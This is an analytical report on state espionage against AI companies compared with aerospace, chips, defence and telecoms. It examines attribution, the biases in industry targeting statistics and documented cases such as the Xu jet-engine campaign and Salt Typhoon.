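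Linking the group to a state takes further evidence. In 2013 the American firm Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1. Mandiant had watched the intruders connect to their servers 1,905 times, and more than 97% of those connections came from internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. It traced the activity to the area around a building that housed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The Chinese military hackers indicted in 2014, who had targeted the solar manufacturer's letters to its lawyers, were officers of that unit. American prosecutors therefore reached the same conclusion as Mandiant, though no trial has tested it.

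Intruders can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Careful investigators therefore give little weight to any single trace, and most weight to mistakes that are hard to fake over several years.

An AI company that suspects customers of distilling its models can examine their accounts, payments and questions, and may be able to trace them to the firm that wanted the answers. But those records would rarely show whether a government official knew about the distillation or ordered it.

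Investigators infer motive mainly from what an intruder looked for. An intruder who copies only drawings of jet engines presumably wants to build jet engines, but the motive is less clear when the intruder reads staff email. In unclear cases, analysts also consider the victim's industry and the suspected state's plans. Mandiant noted that the industries APT1 attacked included four of the seven that China's five-year plan had singled out as strategic. It used the plan to explain thefts it had already documented.

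CrowdStrike bases its statement that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" on Chinese policy rather than on a documented theft, such as a record of someone copying model weights out of a company's network. The inference is reasonable, but CrowdStrike could have made it even if no hacker had ever tried to reach an AI model. The same reasoning would also make energy, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors likely high-value targets, since ODNI names all of them as Chinese priorities.

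### Distortions and the replies to them

Analysts find more hostile activity when they look harder for it. CERT-EU, which protects the computer networks of the European Union's institutions, recorded at least 174 hostile groups in 2025, up from 110 the year before. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* attributes growth in recorded cybercrime partly to a real trend and partly to CERT-EU's expanded monitoring. AI companies are now hiring former intelligence officers to look for spies, so reported attempts on those companies will probably rise even if the true number stays the same. American defence contractors with access to classified work already have to report suspicious contacts, so the record for defence is fuller. Better monitoring makes the latest counts more accurate because it finds real attempts that would previously have been missed, but it also makes the increase an unreliable measure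 of how much the threat has grown.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a judgement, and it can hide thefts as well as weak evidence. Officials answer that publishing the evidence would show a foreign service how its operation was discovered, and that members of Congress can question them in private. Some critics think the public version understates the danger. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the assessment's treatment of AI and quantum computing but complain that it "hedges" on specific current cyber operations. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China.

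Agencies and security firms have a reason to exaggerate the threat, because doing so can bring them larger budgets and more sales. The firms also see mainly their own customers' networks, so an industry that buys little protection may look safer than it is. The best reason to trust the firms is that a false accusation would damage the reputation their sales depend on, and cases like Unit 61398 suggest that their attributions can be good. But that record offers less support for their claims about which industry states want most than for their claims about who broke in, because prosecutors and rival firms seldom test the former.

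Political pressure may affect which subjects agencies cover more than what they conclude about each one. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", and an independent official, the analytic ombuds, hears complaints of bias or politicisation. Yet the 2026 assessment follows the order of the president's strategy, and its foreword credits President Trump with sealing the border. Defense One found no meaningful mention in it of AI-made disinformation or election interference, both much discussed at the 2024 hearing. Since that hearing, the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The distillation advisory also had political backing. SecureWorld notes that it cites two White House memoranda, one of them on distillation, and sees it as part of a broader push by the administration.

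China's embassy in Washington makes the accusation most bluntly. Responding to the 2025 assessment, its spokesperson Liu Pengyu said that the United States had long "hyped up" the threat as an excuse for military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. Defenders of the assessments reply that elected leaders are entitled to decide what analysts study, as long as the analysts reach their own conclusions. This is a good reply to the charge that the judgements are false, but it does not help someone who wants to know how AI compares with aerospace if no leader has asked for that comparison.

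Analysts can also err by mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as they do. ODNI writes that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage". An analyst who assumes that Chinese leaders agree will expect them to pursue the most advanced models above almost everything else. If Lohn is right that Chinese developers mostly want cheap AI that is good enough for wide use, that analyst will overestimate how hard China pursues those models. Mirror-imaging can also lead to underestimates, since an analyst who assumes that Chinese companies are as independent of their government as American ones may miss state direction.

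The standard remedy is to test other explanations. ODNI requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives and identify signs that would make one more likely. In the 2026 assessment, ODNI does some of this for missile defence by considering how an American shield might look to Chinese officials who fear a first strike. For AI, repeated attempts to access the weights of unreleased models would suggest that China wants the most capable systems for itself. Bulk querying of models that anyone can pay to use would fit the more modest ambition Lohn describes.

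## What the counts by industry show

Several organisations publish figures on which industries spies and hackers target most. None of the main sets has a separate category for AI companies, so they don't show where AI ranks, as they do for aeronautics or government. The figures still help in judging what the broader categories contain and how many attempts on AI companies those categories could include.

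The organisations collect their cases in different ways. DCSA receives reports from American companies that do classified work. Microsoft (2025) counts the notifications it sends to customers when a state actor targets them. CrowdStrike counts the intrusions it observes, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States. Mandiant, now part of Google, and IBM publish breakdowns of the attacks they handle, whether or not a state is behind them.

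| | What it counts | Period | Largest categories | Where AI would probably fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA | Foreign approaches to defence contractors | Fiscal 2024 | Aeronautics 14%, software 10%, services and other products 10%, electronics 8% | Software |
| Microsoft | Customers targeted by Chinese state actors | July 2024–June 2025 | IT 23%, government 10%, think tanks and NGOs 9%, manufacturing 9% | IT |
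| CrowdStrike | State and criminal intrusions | April 2025–March 2026 | Technology (ranked first) | Technology |
| CSIS | Public cases of Chinese espionage | Since 2000 | Commercial technology 54%, military technology 29% | Commercial technology |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations, including crime | 2025 | High tech 17% | High tech |
| IBM | Attacks of all kinds | 2025 | Manufacturing 27.7% | Technology |

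The last column is based on the category names, so a particular case might belong elsewhere. Universities, car makers and defence contractors also do AI research, so an attempt to steal it could appear under research, manufacturing or defence. DCSA sorts incidents by the technology sought, while Microsoft and CrowdStrike sort them by the victim's business. If a hacker broke into an aircraft maker to copy image-recognition software, DCSA might count the incident under software and Microsoft might count it under manufacturing or defence.

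### What defence contractors report

DCSA's figures come closest to a count of attempts to obtain technology. American contractors with access to classified work must file a suspicious contact report when someone appears to seek unauthorised access. About 13,000 facilities are covered, and they filed more than 32,000 reports in the fiscal year to September 2024. DCSA counted 2,700 incidents that year. If its percentages for each technology refer to those incidents, about 380 concerned aeronautics, 270 software and 215 electronics.

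Even if every software incident had been an attempt to get AI, AI would have had fewer incidents than aeronautics. Some attempts to get AI may be counted in other categories, for example when the AI was part of a drone. Chips are presumably counted under electronics with many other components, so these figures do not allow a comparison of AI with semiconductors.

The ranking also reflects who has to report. Companies with security clearances mostly work on defence, so their reports are mostly about defence technology. An AI company without a clearance has no duty to tell DCSA about a suspicious job applicant or an odd request from a foreign university. If it tells only the FBI, or nobody, the incident isn't counted. Aeronautics' lead is therefore good evidence that foreign collectors still want aircraft technology badly, but weak evidence that they want it more than AI.

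Contractors' reports include approaches to people, which records of network intrusions mostly miss. Résumés sent to contractors made up 28% of the reported collection attempts, more than any other method, and 32% of incidents arrived by email. DCSA describes a shift towards approaching people and away from purely technical attacks. An AI company that receives thousands of job applications might not recognise a résumé sent for this purpose.

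A résumé is also ambiguous evidence, because a foreign graduate who wants a job and an agent who wants access can send much the same one. The total therefore depends on how DCSA tells them apart. The agency attributes 43% of the incidents to East Asia and the Pacific, but that figure is not China's share, because the region also includes North Korea and American allies.

Outside inspectors check contractors' security. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 unresolved vulnerabilities at contractors' facilities. If each review covered a different facility, inspectors saw roughly a third of the facilities that year. The reviews don't guarantee that contractors notice every approach, but they give contractors a reason to keep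 looking and reporting. They don't cover AI companies without clearances.

### Why the IT figure says little about AI

Technology firms top both Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's lists of targeted industries, which analysts could cite as evidence that AI is a high-priority target. Microsoft's breakdown by country is a good test of whether AI is the reason. China wants to lead the world in AI, while Iran and North Korea cannot compete for that lead. If the pursuit of AI explained most state activity against IT firms, those firms should account for a noticeably larger share of China's targeting than of Iran's or North Korea's.

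Foreign states do not target AI as intensively as other strategic industries. IT firms accounted for 26% of the state targeting that Microsoft recorded. The share was 23% for China, 21% for Iran and 33% for North Korea. Russia targeted IT firms much less (10%) and concentrated on governments (25%) because of the war in Ukraine. Microsoft says Iran targets IT providers for their access to customers, while North Korea seeks cryptocurrency and paid remote jobs. CrowdStrike also found that Chinese groups break into technology firms partly to reach the firms' customers.

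Manufacturers made up 9% of China's targeting, against 4% of North Korea's and 3% each of Iran's and Russia's. This is consistent with China wanting to learn how other countries make things, and it supports the view that the older industrial targets still matter most. The evidence is only suggestive, because Microsoft does not separate makers of chips, aircraft and furniture. The percentages are also shares of each state's own targeting, so they don't show which state attacked manufacturers most often.

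Microsoft describes most of this activity as espionage against traditional intelligence targets. It says only "a minority of attacks" sought proprietary information for economic advantage, and gives attacks on defence suppliers as an example. A table of all state targeting therefore mostly counts attempts to learn what governments, experts and activists are thinking. An industry could be a spy service's top target for technology theft and still rank low in it.

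In the same document, for example, Microsoft's analysts write that Chinese actors "primarily targeted" a short list of sectors that includes military and defence organisations. Yet defence is not among the ten sectors in Microsoft's table for China, the last two of which have 2% each. The ten add up to 73%, and the remaining 27% must be spread over sectors with no more than about 2% each. Microsoft may have counted some military bodies as government, or its analysts may have considered the importance of the targets as well as their number. AI companies could be missing from the table for similar reasons.

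The location of the targets limits how much of the Chinese total could concern frontier AI. The United States, home to most of the frontier companies, received 35% of the Chinese targeting that Microsoft recorded, while Thailand received 14%, Taiwan 12% and South Korea 8%. Most of the activity outside the United States must have had some other purpose. Taiwan and South Korea make many of the world's most advanced chips, but Microsoft reports regions and sectors separately, so its figures don't show how many of the attempts in those two places targeted chip makers.

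Attempts on Google's AI developers would mostly appear in Google's records, not Microsoft's. No AI company's share of Microsoft's notifications is public, so even if Microsoft had seen all of an intense campaign against one laboratory, readers could not detect it from the total.

The next edition of Microsoft's report (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, lists attacks on AI among its ten main findings. It warns that attackers can steal computing capacity, extract data, or make AI systems run malicious commands. The finding covers AI wherever people use it, including at banks and hospitals, so such attacks could multiply without any state trying harder to obtain frontier technology.

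### Crime and espionage in the same totals

CrowdStrike's figures of June 2026 need particular care because three of its percentages look as though they belong together.

The first figure is the share of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology firms that China-linked groups carried out, which was more than 58%. It doesn't measure how much of China's targeting was aimed at technology firms, or how much of any targeting was aimed at AI. For example, if China-linked groups carried out 58 of 100 state intrusions at technology firms and 580 of 1,000 at aircraft makers, their share would be 58% in both industries, even though they had targeted aircraft makers ten times as often.

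The second figure concerns hands-on operations, in which an intruder works inside a network directly instead of relying on malware. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima accounted for 47% of the state-sponsored hands-on operations at technology firms. The group is known for seeking jobs under false identities, mainly for the money, so much of the recorded state activity against the technology industry is closer to payroll fraud than to technology theft.

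Third, criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on operations against technology firms. China's 58% and Famous Chollima's 47% add up to 105%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of cases. Targeted intrusions and hands-on operations are different totals, and CrowdStrike does not give the number of cases in either. China's share of all hands-on operations therefore cannot be calculated by multiplying the remaining 35% by 58%.

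If states carried out all of the 35% of hands-on operations that criminals did not, Famous Chollima accounted for 0.47 × 0.35, or about 16% of the total. All other state groups combined, including the Chinese ones, then accounted for no more than 19%, and an unknown fraction of that was aimed at AI.

CrowdStrike's best evidence for technology's high rank is that five China-linked groups targeted it more than any other industry. This finding compares industries and concerns only states. But CrowdStrike counts chip makers and AI companies together, so the finding doesn't show which of the two was targeted more. One of the five groups, Murky Panda, tried common passwords at more than 340 mainly American organisations in many sectors. Such a campaign produces a high count with little effort per target, and who falls victim may depend largely on whose passwords are weak.

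Criminals can distort a ranking much more than that. In the year that CrowdStrike examined, extortion gangs named 572 technology organisations on the websites where they threaten to publish stolen data, and only nine defence organisations, a ratio of more than 60 to one. That ratio is not evidence of what foreign governments want, but any table that covers all attacks includes cases like these.

Mandiant's and IBM's tables do cover all attacks. High technology accounted for 17% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, while IBM put manufacturing first with 27.7%. The two firms have different clients and use different categories, and neither figure separates states from criminals. ITPro's *Microsoft issues warning over “opportunistic” cyber criminals targeting big business* reports that, in Microsoft's 2025 figures, money was the motive in at least 52% of incidents, while attacks purely for espionage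 made up 4%.

If IBM's cases had a similar mix, 40 of every 1,000 would be pure espionage. Even if all 40 targeted a single industry, they would raise its share by only four percentage points. Factories are obvious targets for extortion because they lose money every hour their machines stand still, and extortion alone could put manufacturing first. Mandiant may see more espionage than IBM does, since companies often call it in for difficult intrusions, but its total would still need to be broken down by attacker to show anything about states.

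### Cases that became public

CSIS excludes crime by listing only Chinese espionage, and found 224 cases since 2000. Where it could identify the actor and the aim, 54% of the cases were attempts to obtain commercial technology, 29% military technology, and 17% information about civilian agencies or politicians. Hacking featured in 46%. CSIS warns that many cases involved both commercial and military technology.

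An attempt to steal from an AI company would normally count as commercial, a broad category that includes thefts of paint technology, pesticides and rice seeds as well as methods of making chips. The size of the category confirms that China's interests extend well beyond weapons, but it doesn't show which commercial industries China targets most. A researcher could sort the cases by industry, since CSIS describes each one, but the results would be skewed towards older industries. Aerospace companies have had since 2000 to accumulate cases, while OpenAI has existed only since 2015 and attracted little public notice in its early years.

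The rules for inclusion affect the ranking too. CSIS leaves out attempts to smuggle controlled goods, usually weapons or restricted technology, to China. Adding them would probably move defence and chips up relative to AI software, which doesn't have to be physically shipped. It also leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property, over five times the number of cases on the list. These omissions make sense in a study of espionage, but they mean that the list covers only some of the ways technology reaches China.

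The state's role varies even among the cases on the list. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49% of the cases where CSIS could identify the actor. Private Chinese citizens were responsible for 41%, and non-Chinese people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials, for 10%. Counting only military and government employees would exclude about half of these cases. The effect on each industry's count would depend on whether its secrets tend to be taken by military hackers or by departing staff.

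The counts also include only cases that became public, usually because prosecutors brought charges, a company announced a breach or a security firm published its findings. CSIS says its list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". The number of cases rose after 2009, but CSIS cannot say how much of the rise came from more spying and how much from Washington's greater willingness to name China.

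Academic datasets have better-defined categories, but not one for AI developers. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which several European research institutes maintain, codes incidents by the type of attacker and victim, so users can separate state operations from crime and identify victims in telecoms, energy or the defence industry. An AI developer would fall into one of the broader classes of company. The repository also relies on public reports, so it would miss a theft that the victim kept secret.

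### Changes from year to year

A rise in the counts over time could be informative even if their level is uncertain, because some of the errors stay the same from year to year. But the totals are unstable. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security firm Trellix saw a 41.4% drop in China-linked activity between April and September 2026. A possible explanation is a change in Beijing's priorities.

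Such a drop can raise AI's share of the total without any increase in attempts on AI companies, so someone who saw only the shares might wrongly infer a surge in targeting. If attempts on AI companies had stayed level over the six months while all other activity fell enough to cut the total by 41.4%, AI's share would have risen by 71%, for example from 2% to 3.4%.

Microsoft's researchers also saw intense activity in the same period. They found that in September 2026 a China-linked group called Storm-0940 used an AI-supported hacking tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's article *Microsoft, Çin bağlantılı aktörün yapay zeka kullanarak yüzlerce kuruluşu hedef aldığını belirtti*. In many of the attacks the group gained privileged access to the victim's cloud systems, in some cases less than three hours after choosing the target. The victims were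 in sectors including aerospace and defence, semiconductors, software, energy, law and the media.

Trellix and Microsoft can both be right, because a campaign that makes up a large share of one firm's records may make up very little of another's. The campaign also weakens the link between counts and effort. When people had to carry out each intrusion by hand, a hundred intrusions took a fair amount of work, so a count could serve as a crude measure of how much effort a state was prepared to make. A group that automates its attacks can add hundreds of organisations to the count in a month, while a patient attempt to recruit one engineer at an AI company adds only one.

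Politics can also affect the totals. CSIS found that reported cases fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by their governments, then recovered within a year. A comparison that started during the dip would make attacks on almost any industry appear to be growing rapidly.

### Attempts per company

The figures so far are counts and shares, which tend to be higher for industries with many firms. DCSA's data also give a rough rate of 0.21 incidents per facility in the year (2,700 incidents at about 13,000 facilities), or about one per facility every five years.

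If each of five frontier AI companies had one comparable incident a year, each company's rate would be nearly five times that of the average contractor facility. But the five incidents would make up less than 0.2% of a DCSA total that included them, too small a share to show up in a rounded industry table. The figure of one incident a year is hypothetical, and quite low for companies whose executives say that spies are targeting them. To match aeronautics' count of about 380, each AI company would need 76 incidents a year.

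However, the comparison of rates exaggerates how heavily AI is targeted, because the average contractor facility is a poor match for a leading AI company. Many of the 13,000 facilities are small, and foreign services presumably concentrate on the few that design fighters or submarines. If half of the 2,700 incidents had occurred at the 100 most attractive facilities, those would have averaged 13.5 each, and the other 12,900 about 0.1. An AI company with one incident a year would then have nearly ten times as many as an ordinary supplier, but less than a tenth as many as a top weapons designer. DCSA's totals do not show how the incidents were distributed, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

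The choice of unit also matters. If an AI company had 5,000 employees and a contractor facility had 100, one incident a year at the company would be 0.2 per 1,000 employees, while the facility's 0.21 incidents a year would be 2.1 per 1,000, about ten times as many. A rate per employee may be fairer for approaches to individuals, such as recruitment attempts, since a larger staff offers more people to approach. A rate per company is more sensible for attempts to copy a finished model, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

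The rate therefore somewhat supports the view that AI companies are among the top targets, but only if we assume that they experience such incidents regularly. The calculation uses an invented number, and no cross-industry dataset contains the real one.

### What would make a ranking possible

Better categories would be the easiest improvement. Compilers could label each case by the victim's business and by what the attacker sought. The first label would need separate entries for frontier AI companies, other AI developers, chip makers and ordinary software firms. The second would distinguish model weights and research methods from customers' data, money and computing capacity. A break-in at an AI company to read a politician's chatbot conversations would then no longer be mistaken for theft of AI technology. A third label, for the type of attacker, would separate state operations from crime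 and have its own entry for cases where the state's role is unclear.

A fair comparison would also require frontier AI companies, chip makers and civilian aircraft makers to report suspicious contacts under the same duty and definition as contractors with clearances. Current AI rules have a different purpose. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, requires companies to report unauthorised access to model weights only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign service could copy an entire model without triggering that provision. It could also approach staff, the kind of contact that dominates the contractors' reports.

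A duty to report does not reveal attempts that a company fails to notice. Inspectors could estimate the share that companies miss by staging harmless approaches, such as false job applications, and seeing which ones are reported. If AI companies reported 80% of these and aircraft makers 40%, then 40 recorded attempts in each industry would suggest about 50 real ones on AI companies and 100 on aircraft makers. The correction would be rough, because a good intelligence service is harder to spot than an inspector imitating one, but it would be better than assuming that companies in every industry notice the same share of attempts.

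Effort is harder to record, but victims know some details that help gauge it: how long an intruder stayed, how many employees were approached, whether the attacker returned after being removed, and whether it used a previously unknown software flaw. States rarely use such flaws against unimportant targets. These details would let an analyst distinguish a sustained operation from an automated sweep, which current counts record in the same way.

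AI companies have reasonable objections to this. Reports can leak, and with only five frontier companies, even a total may identify a victim. If a government announced two thefts of model weights in a year, customers and investors would soon start guessing which companies were the victims. The government could reduce that risk by publishing totals that cover several years, or by sharing the details only with officials and the companies.

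Totals over several years would also be more reliable. If the five companies together averaged five incidents a year, and the incidents were independent, the yearly number would fall anywhere from two to nine in about 93% of years, by chance alone. The rate per company could then look like twice the contractors' average in one year and almost nine times in another, even if no foreign state had changed what it was doing.

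## How states have targeted chips, aircraft, defence and telecoms

Individual campaigns show how much work a state will put into getting one piece of technology, which annual totals cannot. Court records, criminal charges and security firms' investigations describe several campaigns in enough detail to compare them with efforts to target AI. The best documented campaign targeted an aircraft engine.

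### A jet engine for the C919

In December 2009 COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company, chose CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aviation of the United States and Safran of France, to supply the engine for its planned C919 airliner. A month later, hackers broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles. According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*, CrowdStrike took the timing as a sign that state-owned companies had identified the technology they lacked and intelligence officers had then targeted the firms that had it.

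The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes charges brought in October 2018 against ten people, including two officers of the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors alleged that the officers and a team of hackers concentrated on a single turbofan engine from January 2010 to May 2015. They said the team broke into the French manufacturer and into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine, using deceptive emails and malware planted on victims' own websites to infect visitors.

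Insiders at the French company's office in Suzhou helped the hackers. In January 2014 an employee there infected a company computer with malware from an intelligence officer. The officer had recruited the employee two months earlier, and the employee used a USB drive to install the malware, according to Paganini's *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* (2019). In February foreign police told the company about the malware. The office's head of IT and security warned the conspirators, who had an incriminating internet domain deleted the same day. Prosecutors also said that one of the hackers gave the team's malware to a friend, who used it for separate break-ins.

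Those charges remain allegations, but in 2021 a jury convicted another officer from the Jiangsu branch, Yanjun Xu, whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Judge Davis wrote in *United States v. Xu* (2024) that between 2013 and 2018 Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from companies such as Honeywell, Safran and Boeing to give paid talks in China. Before each visit, Xu told Chinese aviation experts which technology was wanted. The experts then met the visitor, assessed the value of the information and suggested what to ask for next. While the hosts took their guests to dinner, officers hacked or copied the computers left in the hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The jury also heard that Xu had directed others to plant malware at the French manufacturer.

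In 2017 Xu's group turned to GE Aviation's composite fan blades, which no other company had been able to duplicate. A GE engineer accepted an invitation through LinkedIn to give a talk. Before the trip he copied five export-controlled training documents onto a personal computer, and he received $3,500 for the talk and expenses. The FBI questioned him that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu kept asking him for files and in April 2018 travelled to Belgium to meet him. Police arrested Xu there. He was carrying $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards. Agents also recovered a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about the fan blades.

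The judge who sentenced Xu to 20 years had to estimate the loss that he intended to cause GE. Probation officials put it at $65 million to $150 million, based on what GE spends to develop an engine. Xu's lawyers argued for zero, saying that any loss of competitive advantage was speculative. The judge cautiously assumed that a Chinese rival would take no more than 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year, and arrived at $50.1 million. GE probably lost far less, since by 2018 the FBI controlled what Xu received, including a two-page document that GE had agreed to hand over. Xu served only part of his sentence. Fox News reported that President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner swap.

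The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* describes another attempt to steal GE's trade secrets, separate from Xu's. A jury found that an engineer had conspired to steal them for China's benefit.

### Chips, where the state's part is less clear

Courts confirmed only part of American officials' claim that Micron's memory-chip technology was stolen for China. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer that did not make this kind of memory, hired three people from Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan. UMC put one of them in charge of negotiating an agreement to develop memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. The other two brought Micron's confidential files with them.

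UMC's IT department found some of the files on an employee's computer. The executive in charge of the project then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so staff could keep using Micron's information unnoticed. One engineer used a stolen file to adjust UMC's design rules. When Taiwanese investigators searched the offices, the two engineers asked a colleague to hide papers, storage drives and a laptop. UMC admitted these facts in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*.

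A judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024 because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, as Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* reports. The three former Micron employees never appeared in court. A theft took place, and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, stood to gain from it, but prosecutors charged no intelligence officer.

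An even more prominent chip theft had no known link to a state. TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, lost secrets of its advanced 2-nanometre process to Chen Li-ming, a former engineer who had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker. Chen wanted to help the unit win more orders from TSMC, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). The thefts ran from 2023 to 2025, and the court fined the unit 150 million Taiwan dollars, the Jiji news agency reported in *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft*.

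Chen received ten years in prison, and three TSMC employees received between two and six (Taipei Times, 2026). Two of the sentences became final in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Taiwan prosecuted the case under its National Security Act, so someone classifying cases by the law involved could easily mistake it for foreign espionage.

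A third Taiwanese case may turn out to be state theft. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. They discovered the alleged copying while investigating an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military, as James reported in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026). An indictment is weaker evidence than a conviction, and taking 21 documents would be a small theft compared with five years of work on an engine.

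Most of the known leaks in South Korea have involved people who changed jobs. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing methods for making memory chips to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker with state investors. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over leaks to CXMT. They alleged that one of them had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand, and that CXMT had obtained methods belonging to Samsung's rival SK Hynix through a supplier. CXMT's state investors may have encouraged it to hire people from Samsung, but it would also have had its own reasons to do so, because it was trying to catch up.

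The clearest public evidence of state actors pursuing chip makers comes from email security research. *Phish and Chips*, by the American security firm Proofpoint, describes three Chinese state-sponsored groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. One posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruitment staff from hijacked university accounts. Another invented an investment firm and approached bank analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies. The third sent false security warnings to a chip company it had already tried to hack in November 2024.

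The second group's operators made typing errors in their commands, which suggests that they were typing them by hand. They looked around each infected computer and installed further tools only if the victim seemed interesting. Proofpoint judges that all three campaigns were most likely motivated by espionage, but it infers their goal, self-sufficiency in chips, from Chinese policy. It does not report that any group obtained a chip design.

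Proofpoint had seen only sporadic targeting of the chip industry before March 2025, although it accepts that Chinese groups had routinely pursued chip makers for years. A Proofpoint researcher told Tech Wire Asia (2025) that the attacks were now reaching organisations the firm had never seen targeted before. Anyone relying only on Proofpoint's records in 2024 would therefore have underestimated China's interest in chips. A security firm that sees few attempts on AI companies could likewise be underestimating states' interest in AI.

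### Defence, from the F-35 to drones

Hackers have taken data on the F-35 fighter at least three times. In April 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about its design and electronics in break-ins going back to 2007. Former officials suspected China, but no court has examined the case.

A later theft did end in a conviction. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade who worked partly from Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China from October 2008 to March 2014. Su told the hackers which companies and people to target, chose which files to take from the lists they sent back, and translated some of the contents. The group stole a large amount of material on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft and sought data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. American prosecutors linked the hackers to the Chinese military.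 A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

Su's part in the scheme explains why a state might want a businessperson involved. A hacker can copy a directory of several hundred thousand files but may not know which of them an aircraft designer needs. Xu used engineers from state-owned companies to identify useful information in the same way.

In the third theft, in 2016, an intruder spent several months in the network of an Australian subcontractor and took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment. The company had about 50 employees and one person looking after its computers. The theft shows how exposed small suppliers can be, but the Australian government did not name a culprit when it disclosed the theft in 2017, so the case does not add to the evidence against any one state. Yu Long's attempt to carry papers on the F-35's engine to China did not involve hacking.

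In February 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that China leads in espionage against defence and aerospace firms, based on two years of observations (Phillips, 2026, *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*). Google's own summary also states that, beyond this sector, China had run more campaigns in the last several years than any other country or category of attacker. A large count for defence therefore partly reflects how active Chinese groups are everywhere.

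The methods in the same findings resemble those in the older cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one Chinese group sent tailored emails to current and former employees of major aerospace and defence contractors. Another probed the login pages of North American contractors and hid where its traffic came from. Chinese groups often enter through devices at the edge of a company's network, which security software may not monitor. Iranian hackers built fake résumé and personality-test apps to infect the devices of people in the aerospace industry, and North Korean hackers offered fake jobs.

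Much of the Russian activity sought battlefield intelligence rather than technology. Russian groups targeted the phones and messages of Ukrainian soldiers and drone operators, sometimes by imitating the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage battles. Such operations can reveal a unit's location or plans, but they rarely yield a weapon design. A comparison that uses defence as the benchmark for technology theft should exclude them, because counting them would overstate how heavily defence is targeted for its technology.

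### Telecoms, where the prize is the customers

Salt Typhoon's intrusions at American telecoms companies were among the most damaging espionage campaigns on record, but the intruders had little interest in telecoms technology. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about wiretaps ordered by American courts, which China could use to learn which of its agents were under surveillance. The White House said nine American telecoms companies were victims.

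In August 2025 American and allied agencies dated the activity to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese technology companies that supply China's military and intelligence services. Private contractors seem to have done much of the work, and no named officer has been put on trial, but the state's role is better established than in the chip cases.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes a second suspected Chinese group, besides Salt Typhoon, that has targeted telecoms companies and governments in dozens of nations on four continents. Google had tracked the group since 2017, and disrupted the campaign with its partners in February 2026. Given the length and reach of these operations, telecoms would be near the top of any ranking of industries by how much effort states put into targeting them, unless the ranking counted only attempts to obtain an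 industry's technology.

Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google describe intrusions by suspected Chinese attackers since March 2025 at software providers, technology companies and law firms in the United States. They think the attackers may have wanted to get into the systems of the victims' customers and to steal material that would help them find unknown software flaws.

### The marks of heavy targeting

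The engine campaign had most of the features we would expect from a state that badly wants a technology. Intelligence officers identified by prosecutors pursued one component for more than five years, combined hacking with recruitment, and targeted parts makers as well as the leading firms. The campaign also took a lot of labour. The five hackers charged would have spent about 27 staff-years on it if they had worked on it full time, not counting the time of officers, insiders and engineers. They may well have had other assignments, but other people who were not charged may have worked with them.

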